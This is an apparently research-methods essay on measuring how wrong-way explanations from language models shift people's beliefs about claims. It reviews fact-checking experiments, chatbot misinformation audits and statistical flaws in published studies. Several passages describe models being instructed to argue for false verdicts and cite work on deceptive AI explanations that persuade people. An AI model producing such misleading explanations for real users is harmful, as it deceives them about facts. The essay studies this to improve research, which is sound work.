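Even so, the experiment is a reason to measure understanding separately from belief. Someone can accept the right label but come away with a worse idea of why it is right, and a question about the label alone would not detect this. Researchers studying reinforcement should keep explanations that give a bad reason for the correct label out of the wrong-way group, because they still argue for that label, and a reader who spots the bad reason may just find them weak.

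### Four sources of wrong-way explanations

Mistakes that models actually make are the most realistic material for an experiment, because people meet them outside the laboratory. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked, and found plenty of mistakes. They scored the models with macro F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and here gives each of PolitiFact's six labels equal weight. Standard models that saw only the claim and its speaker scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. Many of the mistakes would also be useless in an experiment, because a model that rates a "True" claim "Mostly true" is counted as wrong even though it hasn't argued against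 the claim.

Models' real mistakes are also more common on hard claims. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools err more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). If the wrong explanations in an experiment come mostly from obscure claims and the right ones from familiar claims, the experiment partly compares claims rather than explanations. Participants probably also know less about the obscure claims, so they could be easier to persuade on those claims whatever the explanation says.

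One way around this is to look for claims on which the same model gives different verdicts on different attempts. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people judged the political leaning of news articles with a model's help. The researchers generated the model's brief and detailed explanations separately, so its label for an article could differ between the two. However, relying on such cases will leave a researcher with claims that are borderline for the model.

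Instructing a model to argue for an assigned verdict avoids the problem, because it produces a case for each verdict on the same claim. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions and had GPT-4o argue for and against both the right answer and a wrong one. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was "bedroom", and the argument against it called a bedroom "a communal space shared with others in many households". People who had read an argument rated the answer's plausibility from 1 to 5, and Palta and colleagues compared these ratings with ones from other people who had read no argument.

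The table gives the average change in plausibility, first for questions about social situations and then for questions about general common sense.

| | Argument for the answer | Argument against the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | −0.26, −0.44 | −1.39, −1.08 (wrong-way) |
| **Wrong answer** | +0.47, +0.45 (wrong-way) | −0.49, −0.45 |

Arguments against a right answer changed people's ratings more than twice as much as arguments for a wrong answer, although both kinds of explanation point the wrong way. Arguments for the right answer slightly lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that people begin to doubt something obvious when a model defends it as merely "plausible".

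The limits of the scale don't account for the difference between the two wrong-way cells. Ratings for right answers started at about 4.1 to 4.4 and could fall by more than 3 points, while ratings for wrong answers started at about 2.3 to 2.4 and could rise by about 2.6. Arguments against right answers moved ratings by between a third and a half of the available range, compared with less than a fifth for arguments in favor of wrong answers. An experiment that only argues against true claims might therefore show a much larger effect than one that only argues for false claims, even with the same model and readers.

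Instructed arguments are also artificial, because few people tell a chatbot to defend a falsehood. When a researcher assigns the verdict, it is no evidence about the claim, and participants who knew this would have no reason to trust it. An experiment on trust in a model's judgement therefore has to conceal the instruction. (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) studies deliberate deception.) Palta and colleagues also chose GPT-4o from four models because its arguments got the most votes for believability in a small preliminary test. Their results show what a model can do, and a typical chatbot answer might persuade people less.

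A model can also go wrong without being told to mislead if it sees only part of the evidence. This can happen with Gong and colleagues' content and social explanations, since each kind draws on only some of the cues. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, adding summaries of PolitiFact's articles to what the models saw raised scores by 233 percent on average, and the best model reached 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so some of that gain may come from copying the answer.

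Restricting the evidence resembles ordinary use, in which a chatbot may answer without looking anything up, but the researcher can't choose which verdict the explanation supports. A model that judges a claim by its wording will often be right, and the claims it gets wrong will tend to be those with misleading wording. Explanations based on different cues also differ in subject matter, so a reader who cares about sources might prefer the social explanation whichever verdict it supports.

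Finally, a researcher can use a prompt that presupposes a fault. *Plausibility Machines* (Wessel, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 504 US adults read a news article and rated its bias. Some then read a language model's explanation of the bias, some read a human expert's, and a control group read none. Nobody was told who had written the explanation. Only the model's explanations significantly increased how much bias people saw.

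Participants' ratings generally moved closer to those of experts after an explanation. The exception was articles with little or no bias, where people who read the model's explanation saw bias that the experts did not. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, because a model asked to identify bias will identify some however little there is. They report these false positives descriptively, so this finding is less certain than the overall increase in perceived bias.

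Readers who agreed politically with an article tended to show a larger increase in perceived bias after reading the model's explanation, but not after reading the human one. Confirmation bias would predict a smaller increase, because the explanation criticised an article these readers agreed with. They may have seen less bias at first, which would have left more room for an increase.

The watermelon reader's question, "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?", is a prompt of this kind, and people ask such questions in good faith. On factual matters, though, current chatbots often reject the false premise. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story once neutrally and once as if it were true. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery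 that Russia had in fact shelled, and all the chatbots that received it pointed out the error. The model in the media-bias trial may have gone along with its prompt because whether an article is biased is more a matter of judgement than who shelled a building.

A test of confirmation bias needs an argument for each verdict on the same claim. The easiest way to get these is to tell a model which verdict to argue for, so I would not make realism the first priority. A model's real mistakes are better for estimating how much harm chatbots do, provided that the experiment also reflects how often those mistakes occur.

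### How often chatbots are wrong now

The answer depends on what an auditor asks and what counts as a mistake. The chatbots in the July test debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted the rest as failures, including answers that mixed a false story with useful caveats. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots, although Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time.

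In its own audits, NewsGuard also asks chatbots about false claims in the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated such claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28 percent by January 2026. The claims change with the news, so a change in the rate could come from harder or easier questions as well as from the chatbots.

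Ordinary questions produce fewer mistakes, at least in the largest election audit, which tested seven AI products before the US midterm elections using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The nonprofit that ran the audit describes the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), and McQue (2026) reported on it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Across all election questions, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error.

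Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to voting questions one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their testing through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the results with those from the web version and found them similar.

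Other election audits give higher figures. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides and found frequent errors, including a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. A voter guide contains many separate statements, so it has many chances to include a mistake.

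An answer can get one date wrong without being a wrong-way explanation. The tests built on false stories come closer to measuring wrong-way explanations, because a chatbot that fails one has usually supported a false claim. But their questions are unusual, which is why Google objected to the July test. None of these audits measured whether anyone believed the answers.

Error rates also affect how participants in an experiment should respond to explanations. Suppose a chatbot is right three times in four, for true and false claims alike. Its verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a reader who starts at 50 percent should move to 75 percent in favour of the verdict. If a researcher makes half the explanations wrong to balance the design, the ratio falls to 1, and participants should give the verdicts no weight. A participant who trusts the explanations as much as she would outside the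 laboratory will then look gullible, even though that trust is reasonable in everyday use. The researcher can tell participants how often the explanations are right, or keep the share of wrong ones near the real rate and recruit more people to collect enough responses to them.

### Checking the material before anyone reads it

Someone has to read every explanation and confirm which way it argues. NPR's coders asked whether an answer began by giving the right answer or challenging the false premise, whether it analysed the premise or the sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the correct conclusion. An answer with three yeses counted as a debunk, one with three noes as a complete failure, and any other as muddled. The same questions would work for an experiment, with the muddled explanations left out or analysed separately. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers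 had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI presented the false story as a magazine's reporting and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Two participants could read that answer and disagree about whether it supported the claim.

Researchers should fix the length of explanations in advance, since a longer text can give readers more reasons to believe a claim and more to object to. The fuller accounts in Lord and colleagues' death penalty experiment may have done both. Spitzer and colleagues limited their explanations to three sentences and adjusted the wording after trial participants commented on its clarity. A researcher who wants to vary length should shorten a finished explanation instead of generating a new one, which might come with a different verdict.

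Two explanations of the same length can still differ in tone. In Palta and colleagues' radio example, the argument against "bedroom" opens with the claim that it is an implausible choice, while the argument in favour opens with a description of the room and contains no verdict. A reader could find the argument against more forceful for that reason alone. Raters who don't know the correct label can score each text for confidence and emotional language, and the researcher can rewrite pairs whose scores differ.

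Explanations of equal length and tone can still differ in strength, as the plausibility ratings show. The researcher can measure each explanation's strength on people with no view of the claim, then pair explanations that move beliefs by similar amounts in opposite directions. These people should not take part in the main experiment.

The correct label needs checking as well. PolitiFact's scale includes intermediate ratings, and an explanation that calls a "Half True" claim false does not clearly point the wrong way. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact nearly 70 percent of the time when the researchers reduced the labels to true and false. On the full scale, it matched PolitiFact on 10 percent of the "True" claims and 47 percent of the "Mostly True" ones. Using only claims from the two ends of the scale makes the labels more reliable but excludes the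 disputed claims on which people may most want help. It would also help to get a second fact-checker's verdict and to check that the label is still current, because a correct statement about a voting deadline can become false within a year.

After the experiment, participants need to know which explanations were wrong and whether the researchers had asked for them to be wrong. Telling them only that some of the material was false may not be enough, since the students in Anderson and colleagues' firefighter experiment kept much of their belief after such a debriefing. A debriefing should therefore correct the false step in each explanation (for example, the seeds do not swell and block the gut) and give the correct account. Spitzer and colleagues did not test whether corrective feedback could reverse the effects they reported. Researchers can test this by asking participants to rate the claims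 again after the debriefing, and ideally also some weeks later.

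## Testing for confirmation bias with two explanations that disagree

A model will sometimes produce opposing explanations about a claim without being told to, if it judges the claim twice from different evidence. In two experiments, Gong and colleagues used this by having OpenAI's GPT-4o judge each claim once from its wording and once from who said it and where. When the verdicts differed, readers could see one explanation for the claim and one against it, so exactly one of the two contradicted the correct label.

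Two explanations that disagree can be used to test for confirmation bias because evenly balanced evidence should leave an unbiased reader's belief unchanged but strengthen a biased reader's prior belief. Gong and colleagues reported such a test in an appendix and found no strong evidence of an effect specific to conflicting explanations. How much we can learn from this result depends on what people read and how the researchers analysed their answers.

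### How GPT-4o came to disagree with itself

Gong and colleagues used only claims that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "False", and checked the ratings against other sources. For the content explanation, GPT-4o received the claim and instructions to analyse its syntax, meaning and structure. For the social explanation, it also received the setting and the speaker's name, job, party and record of past ratings. Each explanation was two or three sentences long.

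Gong and colleagues used separate prompts because GPT-4o tended to make the two explanations agree when it wrote them together. When it wrote them separately, they conflicted for 58 percent of claims. GPT-4o then gave a final verdict based on both analyses. The researchers ran the process three times, kept the claims whose final verdict never changed, and chose 24 of them, half about COVID-19 and half about politics.

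One claim came from Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, who said in March 2020 that no city in the state could quarantine itself without state approval. Ramos (2020) rated it "True" for PolitiFact in *Cuomo correctly says no quarantine without state approval*. GPT-4o's explanations, paraphrased here, contradicted each other on whether the claim was true.

| Explanation | Argues that the claim is | Reasons |
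|---|---|---|
| Content | False | Opening with "No" makes the claim absolute, which may oversimplify. Passive wording leaves it unclear who has to approve. |
| Social | True | A governor should know the state's rules, and officials have reason to be accurate at a news conference that will be widely reported. |

The wording that GPT-4o called passive ("can quarantine itself") is active. More importantly, neither explanation mentions New York law, which determines whether the claim is true. At the time, Law & Crime, a legal news site, described a "stalemate of sorts" between Cuomo and the mayor of New York City, who had been suggesting a shelter-in-place order. A reader who had followed that dispute would learn little from either explanation.

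Weak explanations make confirmation bias hard to detect. In the log-odds formula, the bias multiplies the strength of the evidence, so a reader who gives too much weight to a very weak explanation still hardly changes their belief.

### Study 1: explanations shown together

The first study had 213 participants from Prolific, an online recruitment site. Each judged eight COVID-19 claims without seeing GPT-4o's final verdict. In the four groups that saw explanations, people called a claim true or false, read one or more explanations, and then judged it again. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The control group judged each claim once, with no explanation.

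| What people saw | People | Correct (%) | Confidence-weighted score (0–100) | Usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 44 | 57.7 | 40.7 | – |
| Content explanation | 40 | 73.1 | 60.1 | 4.39 |
| Social explanation | 43 | 70.6 | 67.0 | 4.55 |
| Two agreeing explanations | 41 | 85.1 | 82.8 | 5.74 |
| Two conflicting explanations | 45 | 60.6 | 44.5 | 4.84 |

People were about as accurate with conflicting explanations as with no explanation. Simple persuasion would produce roughly this result if the two explanations in each pair were about equally strong and cancelled out.

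Readers nevertheless rated pairs of conflicting explanations as more useful than single ones, which led Gong and colleagues to suspect confirmation bias. A reader who sees both sides will always find something that supports her first answer, and may rate the pair as useful for that reason. But readers also rated agreeing pairs as more useful than single explanations, so they may just have liked getting more information.

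The 85.1 percent for agreeing explanations needs care too, because two explanations can agree on the wrong answer. Before choosing the 24 claims, Gong and colleagues scored GPT-4o's final verdicts and found that it was right for only 44 percent of the claims with agreeing explanations, compared with 87 percent of those with conflicting ones. Readers who followed agreeing pairs like those would have been wrong more often than right, so either the pairs in the experiment were much more accurate than the larger set they came from, or the two percentages contain a mistake. The paper recommends making explanations agree, which could make readers less accurate when both explanations support a falsehood, but it doesn't report how many of the agreeing pairs in the experiment supported the correct label.

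The two groups may also have judged claims of different difficulty. Each claim had one pair of explanations, which either agreed or conflicted, so the groups must have judged different claims. But eight claims with agreeing explanations and eight with conflicting ones would make 16, and there were only 12 COVID-19 claims, so the published description must be incomplete. If the agreeing group had easier claims, that explains part of its 24-point lead over the conflicting group. The answers people gave before reading the explanations would show whether the groups were equally accurate at the start, but the paper doesn't report how accurate those answers were.

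### Study 2: one explanation after the other

The second study had 231 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each saw claims about either COVID-19 or politics. Participants read one explanation and judged the claim, then read a second explanation that agreed or conflicted with the first and judged the claim again. Unlike in the first study, they did not judge the claim before reading an explanation. Everyone outside the control group saw both agreeing and conflicting pairs.

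| What people saw | COVID-19: correct (%) | COVID-19: weighted score | Politics: correct (%) | Politics: weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 47.7 | 28.9 | 56.5 | 48.8 |
| Content, then agreeing social | 73.7 | 36.8 | 70.2 | 59.2 |
| Content, then conflicting social | 31.6 | 29.2 | 29.3 | 16.9 |
| Social, then agreeing content | 68.8 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 67.8 |
| Social, then conflicting content | 35.4 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 19.1 |

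Gong and colleagues present these results as confirming Study 1, and agreeing explanations were again associated with higher accuracy. In Study 1, however, accuracy with conflicting explanations was about the same as without help, while here it was 12 to 34 points below that of the control group. Gong and colleagues left the control group out of their statistical tests and don't comment on the gap.

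Accuracy of 22 to 35 percent means that people usually sided with the explanation that supported the wrong answer. A general habit, such as always trusting the speaker's credentials or the last thing they read, would not explain this if content and social explanations were right about equally often, because people would then be correct about half the time. Perhaps the wrong explanations for these claims were more convincing than the correct ones, or the claims themselves were unusually misleading. There is no evidence that this was confirmation bias, because the study did not measure what people believed before they read anything.

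The order of the explanations mattered in one analysis. For COVID-19 claims, the weighted score was 51 points higher with agreeing than with conflicting pairs when the social explanation came first, but only 8 points higher when the content explanation came first. Gong and colleagues suggest that information about a speaker encourages quick judgements, which a second explanation can easily upset. The difference did not appear in unweighted accuracy or for political claims, and it depends heavily on one odd figure, the 36.8 scored by people who read a content explanation and then an agreeing social one. That score is exactly half the group's unweighted accuracy, while the matching group for politics scored 59.2.

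### The test for confirmation bias

In the appendix, Gong and colleagues return to Study 1, where people had given a first answer. They reasoned that if conflicting explanations reinforced confirmation bias, people who read them would change their answers less often than people in the other explanation groups, and would become more confident in the answers they kept.

People in all four groups tended to keep their first answers, and the rates of change did not differ significantly. Among unchanged answers, confidence rose slightly after conflicting explanations, but not significantly more than in the other groups. It rose most after agreeing explanations, significantly more than after conflicting explanations (p = 0.022) or content explanations alone (p = 0.040). Gong and colleagues also found that how often people changed their answers did not depend significantly on which explanation appeared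 at the top of the screen or on whether the top one was correct.

The finding that people rarely changed their minds is hard to reconcile with the main result. If the agreeing group had started at the control group's 57.7 percent, it would have needed to change at least 27 percent of its answers, or about two of the eight per person, to reach 85.1 percent. The conflicting group could have changed just as many answers with little net effect if the changes went in both directions. But if changes were rare, the groups probably started at different percentages.

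Participants' comments seem to suggest that conflicting explanations reinforced their initial views. When Gong and colleagues asked people in Study 2 how they had dealt with these explanations, one wrote that "my initial inclination towards considering the claim as true was reinforced", and another was sure of the final choice after reading many articles about COVID-19. Gong and colleagues take such remarks as a possible sign of confirmation bias.

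The comments do not contradict the null result, because they come from different people doing a different task. They are also weak evidence that the explanations caused any reinforcement. The first participant credited the clear cause and effect in the claim itself, and the second relied on earlier reading. Neither had answered before seeing an explanation, so there is no way to check whether their confidence rose.

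Other participants described the reverse. One initially believed a claim, accepted GPT-4o's point that the claim's language was emotional, and ended up only moderately confident. Gong and colleagues don't report how many people reacted in each way. Asking participants after every claim what influenced their judgment would make this clearer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, participants indicated for each decision whether they had relied on the AI's verdict, its stated certainty, its explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge.

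### The trouble with unchanged answers

Gong and colleagues had a sensible reason to look only at unchanged answers. As in the diagnosis experiment, people who switch rate a different answer the second time, and changing their minds may itself affect their confidence. But whether people switch depends on what they read, so dropping those who switched makes the groups unequal.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose half the readers are 60 percent sure of their first answer and half are 90 percent sure. Every explanation has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a single explanation or agreeing pair supports the reader's first answer half the time. Unbiased readers give every explanation a weight of 1, while biased readers give a weight of 1.5 to congruent explanations and 0.5 to the rest. The table shows the average change in log-odds for the first answer among readers who keep that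 answer.

| | One explanation | Two conflicting explanations | Two agreeing explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased readers | 0.23 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Biased readers | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.16 |

Over *all* unbiased readers, the average change would be zero in every column, because the explanations support and oppose their answers equally often. The increases in the first row come entirely from excluding readers who switch answers. When two agreeing explanations oppose a reader who was 60 percent sure, she switches and is excluded, while a reader whose answer they support stays in and reports more confidence. Conflicting explanations make no unbiased reader switch, so nobody is excluded from that group.

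In both rows, confidence rises most after agreeing explanations, and the gap between agreeing and conflicting explanations is 0.46. We would therefore expect Gong and colleagues' clearest result with or without confirmation bias.

Comparing conflicting pairs with single explanations is more informative. Unbiased readers who keep their answers should gain less confidence from a conflicting pair than from one explanation, and biased readers should gain more. Gong and colleagues found no significant difference in either direction. How often people change their answers is a less useful test of bias, because unbiased readers also have no reason to change theirs after reading two arguments that cancel out.

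The same problem arises outside studies of AI. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give the example of a civics class meant to increase voting. Suppose researchers try to account for students' interest in politics by measuring it after the class and comparing only students with low interest. Those who took the class and still have low interest are mostly the students least likely to vote regardless. The low-interest students who didn't take the class also include some who would have become interested if they had. A class that increases voting could therefore appear to reduce it.

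*Post-treatment problems* (2025) diagrams the same problem. The treatment and some unmeasured trait both affect a third variable, which statisticians call a collider. Selecting people by the collider creates a link between the treatment and the trait, even if the treatment was randomly assigned. In Gong and colleagues' analysis, the collider is whether the reader kept her answer, which depends on the explanations and on how firmly she held her view.

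The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found that nearly half selected cases by, or adjusted for, a variable the treatment could have affected. About one in eight did so even though their own analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable. The resulting error can be of any size and in either direction, and collecting more data does not remove it.

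Röthlingshöfer and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their symptom-checking experiment. Across all trials, the change in participants' confidence was 1.01 points more positive when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. In the 76.5 percent of trials in which participants kept their first diagnosis, the difference was 1.08. The similarity of these results offers limited reassurance, because the first number mixes ratings of old and new diagnoses and the second excludes trials in which participants switched.

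In a true-or-false task, confidence in "true" and confidence in "false" can go on the same scale, so every answer stays in the analysis. Someone who moves from "true" with a confidence of 3 to "false" with a confidence of 2 has gone from +3 to −2, a shift of five points toward "false". This would not work with three possible diagnoses. The scale also jumps from +1 to −1 when someone switches, so it would be worth checking the result with a probability slider.

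Gong and colleagues' existing data would allow a better test. In the two groups that saw a single explanation, some explanations agreed with a person's first answer and others did not. Comparing how far people's views shifted in each case is the interaction test, and it doesn't require pairs of conflicting explanations.

### What a first answer does to the second

Researchers have to ask about a prior belief to measure it, and asking may change how people respond. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that judging a claim before reading may have primed people to defend their first answer. This is the anchoring problem again, and Study 1 cannot measure it because the control group answered only once.

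Study 2 avoided the problem by dropping the first answer, but this left no way to know whose beliefs an explanation supported. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, describe the same dilemma for surveys. Asking a question before the treatment may change how people respond to the treatment, but if the question comes afterwards, the treatment may change their answers. One of the three designs they analyse randomly assigns people to get the question before or after the treatment.

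Blackwell and colleagues use the example of a survey experiment in Kenya that tested whether politicians' appeals about land work better on people who feel insecure about their own land. Half the participants answered the question about land security before hearing the speech, and half afterwards. Estimates from the two halves were broadly similar, but Blackwell and colleagues prove that without further assumptions none of these designs can establish even the direction of such an interaction. The risk from asking first may be small in practice. They cite two recent studies in which the timing of such questions made little difference, although one includes a warning against generalising from its results.

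A test of explanations could use the same approach. Some participants would judge a claim both before and after reading the explanations, and others only afterwards. If the two groups' final answers were similar on average, anchoring would be less of a concern. Researchers could also ask for the first judgement a week or more earlier, among many other claims, so that participants are less likely to remember their answers.

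How researchers filter participants can also affect the result. Gong and colleagues recruited about 50 people per group in Study 1 and removed those who failed a question about what they had read. People with single explanations had to say which verdict the explanation supported, while people with pairs had to say whether the two were consistent. Someone who read only the explanation they agreed with in a conflicting pair might have failed, so the check could have removed some of the people most prone to confirmation bias. The conflicting group lost only about five people, which limits the possible effect on the result. Giving everyone the same attention check before the explanations would avoid this risk.

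### Checking the statistics

Gong and colleagues chose the size of Study 1 for its main comparison of accuracy, not for the confirmation-bias test. They aimed for at least 40 people per group and said this was enough to detect small effects. By the usual conventions, a study with 40 people in each of five groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium effect, and would need about 240 per group to have the same chance of detecting a small one. A comparison of 45 people with 41 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed a moderate confirmation bias.

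Several of the published statistics also don't fit together. Brown and Heathers (2016) devised a check called GRIM, which tests whether a reported average of whole numbers could come from dividing a whole-number total by the number of answers. The control group's 44 people gave 352 answers, and 203 correct answers gives the reported 57.67 percent. Three other groups also pass, but the content group does not. Its 40 people gave 320 answers, and no whole number of correct answers produces the reported 73.06 percent. The closest, 234, gives 73.13. Missing answers or a copying error could explain this small difference. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the check works only when the number of answers is known.

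The spread of the scores is more puzzling. For the group that saw agreeing explanations, the reported standard deviation is 5.02 percentage points, the smallest possible for 41 people with this average. To produce it, 33 people must have got seven of the eight claims right and the other eight people must have got six. This could happen if one agreeing pair was wrong and almost everyone followed the explanations every time, but then carelessness and personal knowledge could have affected very few answers.

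Gong and colleagues compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone's scores and measures how far the ranks differ between groups. The test statistic was 180.10, which means that group membership explained about 85 percent of the variation in ranks. The published means and standard deviations suggest about 33 percent for the scores themselves. The two percentages need not match exactly, but a gap this wide is hard to explain. Counting all 1,704 answers as separate observations doesn't explain it, since that would give a test statistic of about 76.

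The usefulness ratings, which prompted the test for confirmation bias, have a similar problem. The paper reports that people found conflicting explanations significantly more useful than content explanations (p < 0.001) and social ones (p = 0.027). But ordinary t-tests based on the published means and standard deviations give p-values of about 0.10 and 0.28, so the difference that confirmation bias was meant to explain may not be real.

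For the confirmation-bias test, Gong and colleagues report an F statistic of 3.96 and a p-value of 0.014, but not the number of observations. These values fit about 48 observations, but the four groups contained 169 people, which would give a p-value of about 0.009. The difference in confidence would be significant either way, though it is unclear whether the researchers compared people, claims or something else.

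In Study 2 the mismatch is in the opposite direction, with an F statistic too small for the published standard deviations. For COVID-19 claims, average accuracy differed by about 38 points between agreeing and conflicting pairs, and the reported F was 58.8. If the standard deviations were right, F would have to be above 270. Some of the standard deviations may be impossible. The averages fit either five or ten answers per person for each kind of pair, and ten seems unlikely with only 12 claims on each topic. With five answers each, 38 people averaging 73.7 percent must have a standard deviation of at least 9.4 points, but the published figure is 6.8.

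Mislabelled columns or an analysis at the wrong level might explain some of this, but only the original answers can show whether they do. Until someone has checked them, the average accuracies are more trustworthy than the significance tests or anything calculated from the standard deviations. For example, the standardised effect size for agreeing versus conflicting explanations in Study 1 would be more than three standard deviations, which is implausibly large for reading a few sentences. Anyone who includes these studies in a meta-analysis should first ask Gong and colleagues for the data, which could also be used to run the interaction test.

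## Measuring what a wrong explanation adds to a wrong verdict

In Gong and colleagues' experiments, nobody saw a verdict without reasons, so readers who followed a wrong explanation may have found its reasons convincing or may just have accepted the verdict. Likewise, the watermelon reader might have become 80 percent sure even if the chatbot had only answered "Yes, they are harmful", without the paragraph about swelling seeds.

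A researcher can measure what a wrong explanation adds by comparing people who see only a wrong verdict with people who also see an explanation for it. Repeating the comparison with correct verdicts shows whether explanations make people more likely to follow any verdict or wrong verdicts in particular.

### The same headline with and without reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this with 589 people in the United States in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each participant rated 20 news headlines on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. The researchers randomly assigned 289 people to see only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and 300 to see a verdict with an explanation. About half the verdicts each person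 saw were wrong, but participants were not told this until the end.

GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it each headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". They generated five explanations for each verdict, ranked them automatically and checked the best ones by hand, which left 28 headlines with one explanation for each verdict. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In the explanation for the wrong verdict, GPT-3 wrote that this was true because the organisation was launching a bus tour to publicise a campaign with a different name.

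For false headlines, people who saw a wrong verdict gave ratings 0.71 points higher than people who saw a correct one, and explanations widened this gap by 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.01 points (0.71 − 1.72), and explanations widened the gap by 0.40 (0.32 − 0.72). Danry and colleagues describe the regression coefficients −1.72 and −0.72 as decreases in belief, but these are interaction terms, which give the difference between the effect on true headlines and the effect on false ones.

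The table shows the average ratings these coefficients imply, along with those for a second set of participants who rated trivia.

| Average rating, 1–5 | Correct verdict | Correct verdict with reasons | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
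| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

The last two columns show that adding reasons to a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by a quarter of a point and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount. The 0.32 and 0.40 are larger because they also include the effect of reasons on people who saw correct verdicts. The verdict itself had a much bigger effect, accounting for about 70 percent of the gap in belief between people who saw a correct verdict and people who saw a wrong one, when both came with reasons.

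The extra quarter of a point still reversed people's discernment, or how much more they believed true claims than false ones. They rated true headlines 0.22 points above false ones when they saw only wrong verdicts, but rated false headlines 0.28 points above true ones when the wrong verdicts came with reasons.

The trivia results come from an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. It reports the same headline coefficients but 1,192 participants in total, so it looks like a larger study. The additional participants rated only trivia. The headline results in both versions come from the same 589 people, so a review of the evidence should count the two papers as one experiment.

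For trivia, wrong verdicts had a larger effect than for headlines, but explanations added no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and so don't need reasons to change their minds. The watermelon claim is more like trivia than a political headline, so the chatbot's answer alone might have changed the reader's mind about as much as the paragraph did.

### Whether wrong explanations persuade more than correct ones

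Danry and colleagues also conclude that wrong-way explanations are more persuasive than correct ones. They measured how far each rating moved after an explanation, in either direction. For false headlines, ratings moved by 0.39 points on average after a correct explanation and 0.68 after a wrong one. For true headlines, they moved by 0.54 and 0.94. (The published table labels these columns "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items". But together they contain exactly the 6,000 ratings that the 300 people with explanations gave to headlines, split in about the same proportion as the 11 false and 17 true headlines.)

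The researchers suggest that wrong explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as false news does. A simpler possibility is that most people already leaned toward the correct verdict, so a correct explanation had less room to change their views.

We can check this by working out where people started. If everyone moved toward what the explanation argued, people who saw a correct explanation for a false headline must have started at 2.00 on average, since they moved by 0.39 and finished at 1.61. People who saw a wrong explanation would have started at 1.96, since they moved by 0.68 and finished at 2.64. For true headlines, the same calculation gives 3.23 and 3.30. Movement away from the explanation would have made the two estimates in each pair differ more, so the close match suggests that few people moved that way, which is further evidence against a backfire effect.

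A reader who starts at 2 can move down by only 1 point but up by 3. Correct explanations of false headlines moved readers about 39 percent of the available distance, and wrong ones moved them about 23 percent. For true headlines, correct explanations moved readers about 31 percent and wrong ones about 41 percent. Wrong explanations therefore had no general advantage after adjusting for the limits of the scale. They were good at casting doubt on true headlines, much as GPT-4o's arguments were good at casting doubt on right answers in Palta and colleagues' experiment.

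### Logic, knowledge and trust

A reader might resist a wrong explanation because its reasons don't support its conclusion. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. The Planned Parenthood explanation is invalid because the bus tour could be real without there being any "Abort-a-Palooza". The researchers report that people believed false headlines less when the wrong explanation was invalid (−0.35, p = 0.02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

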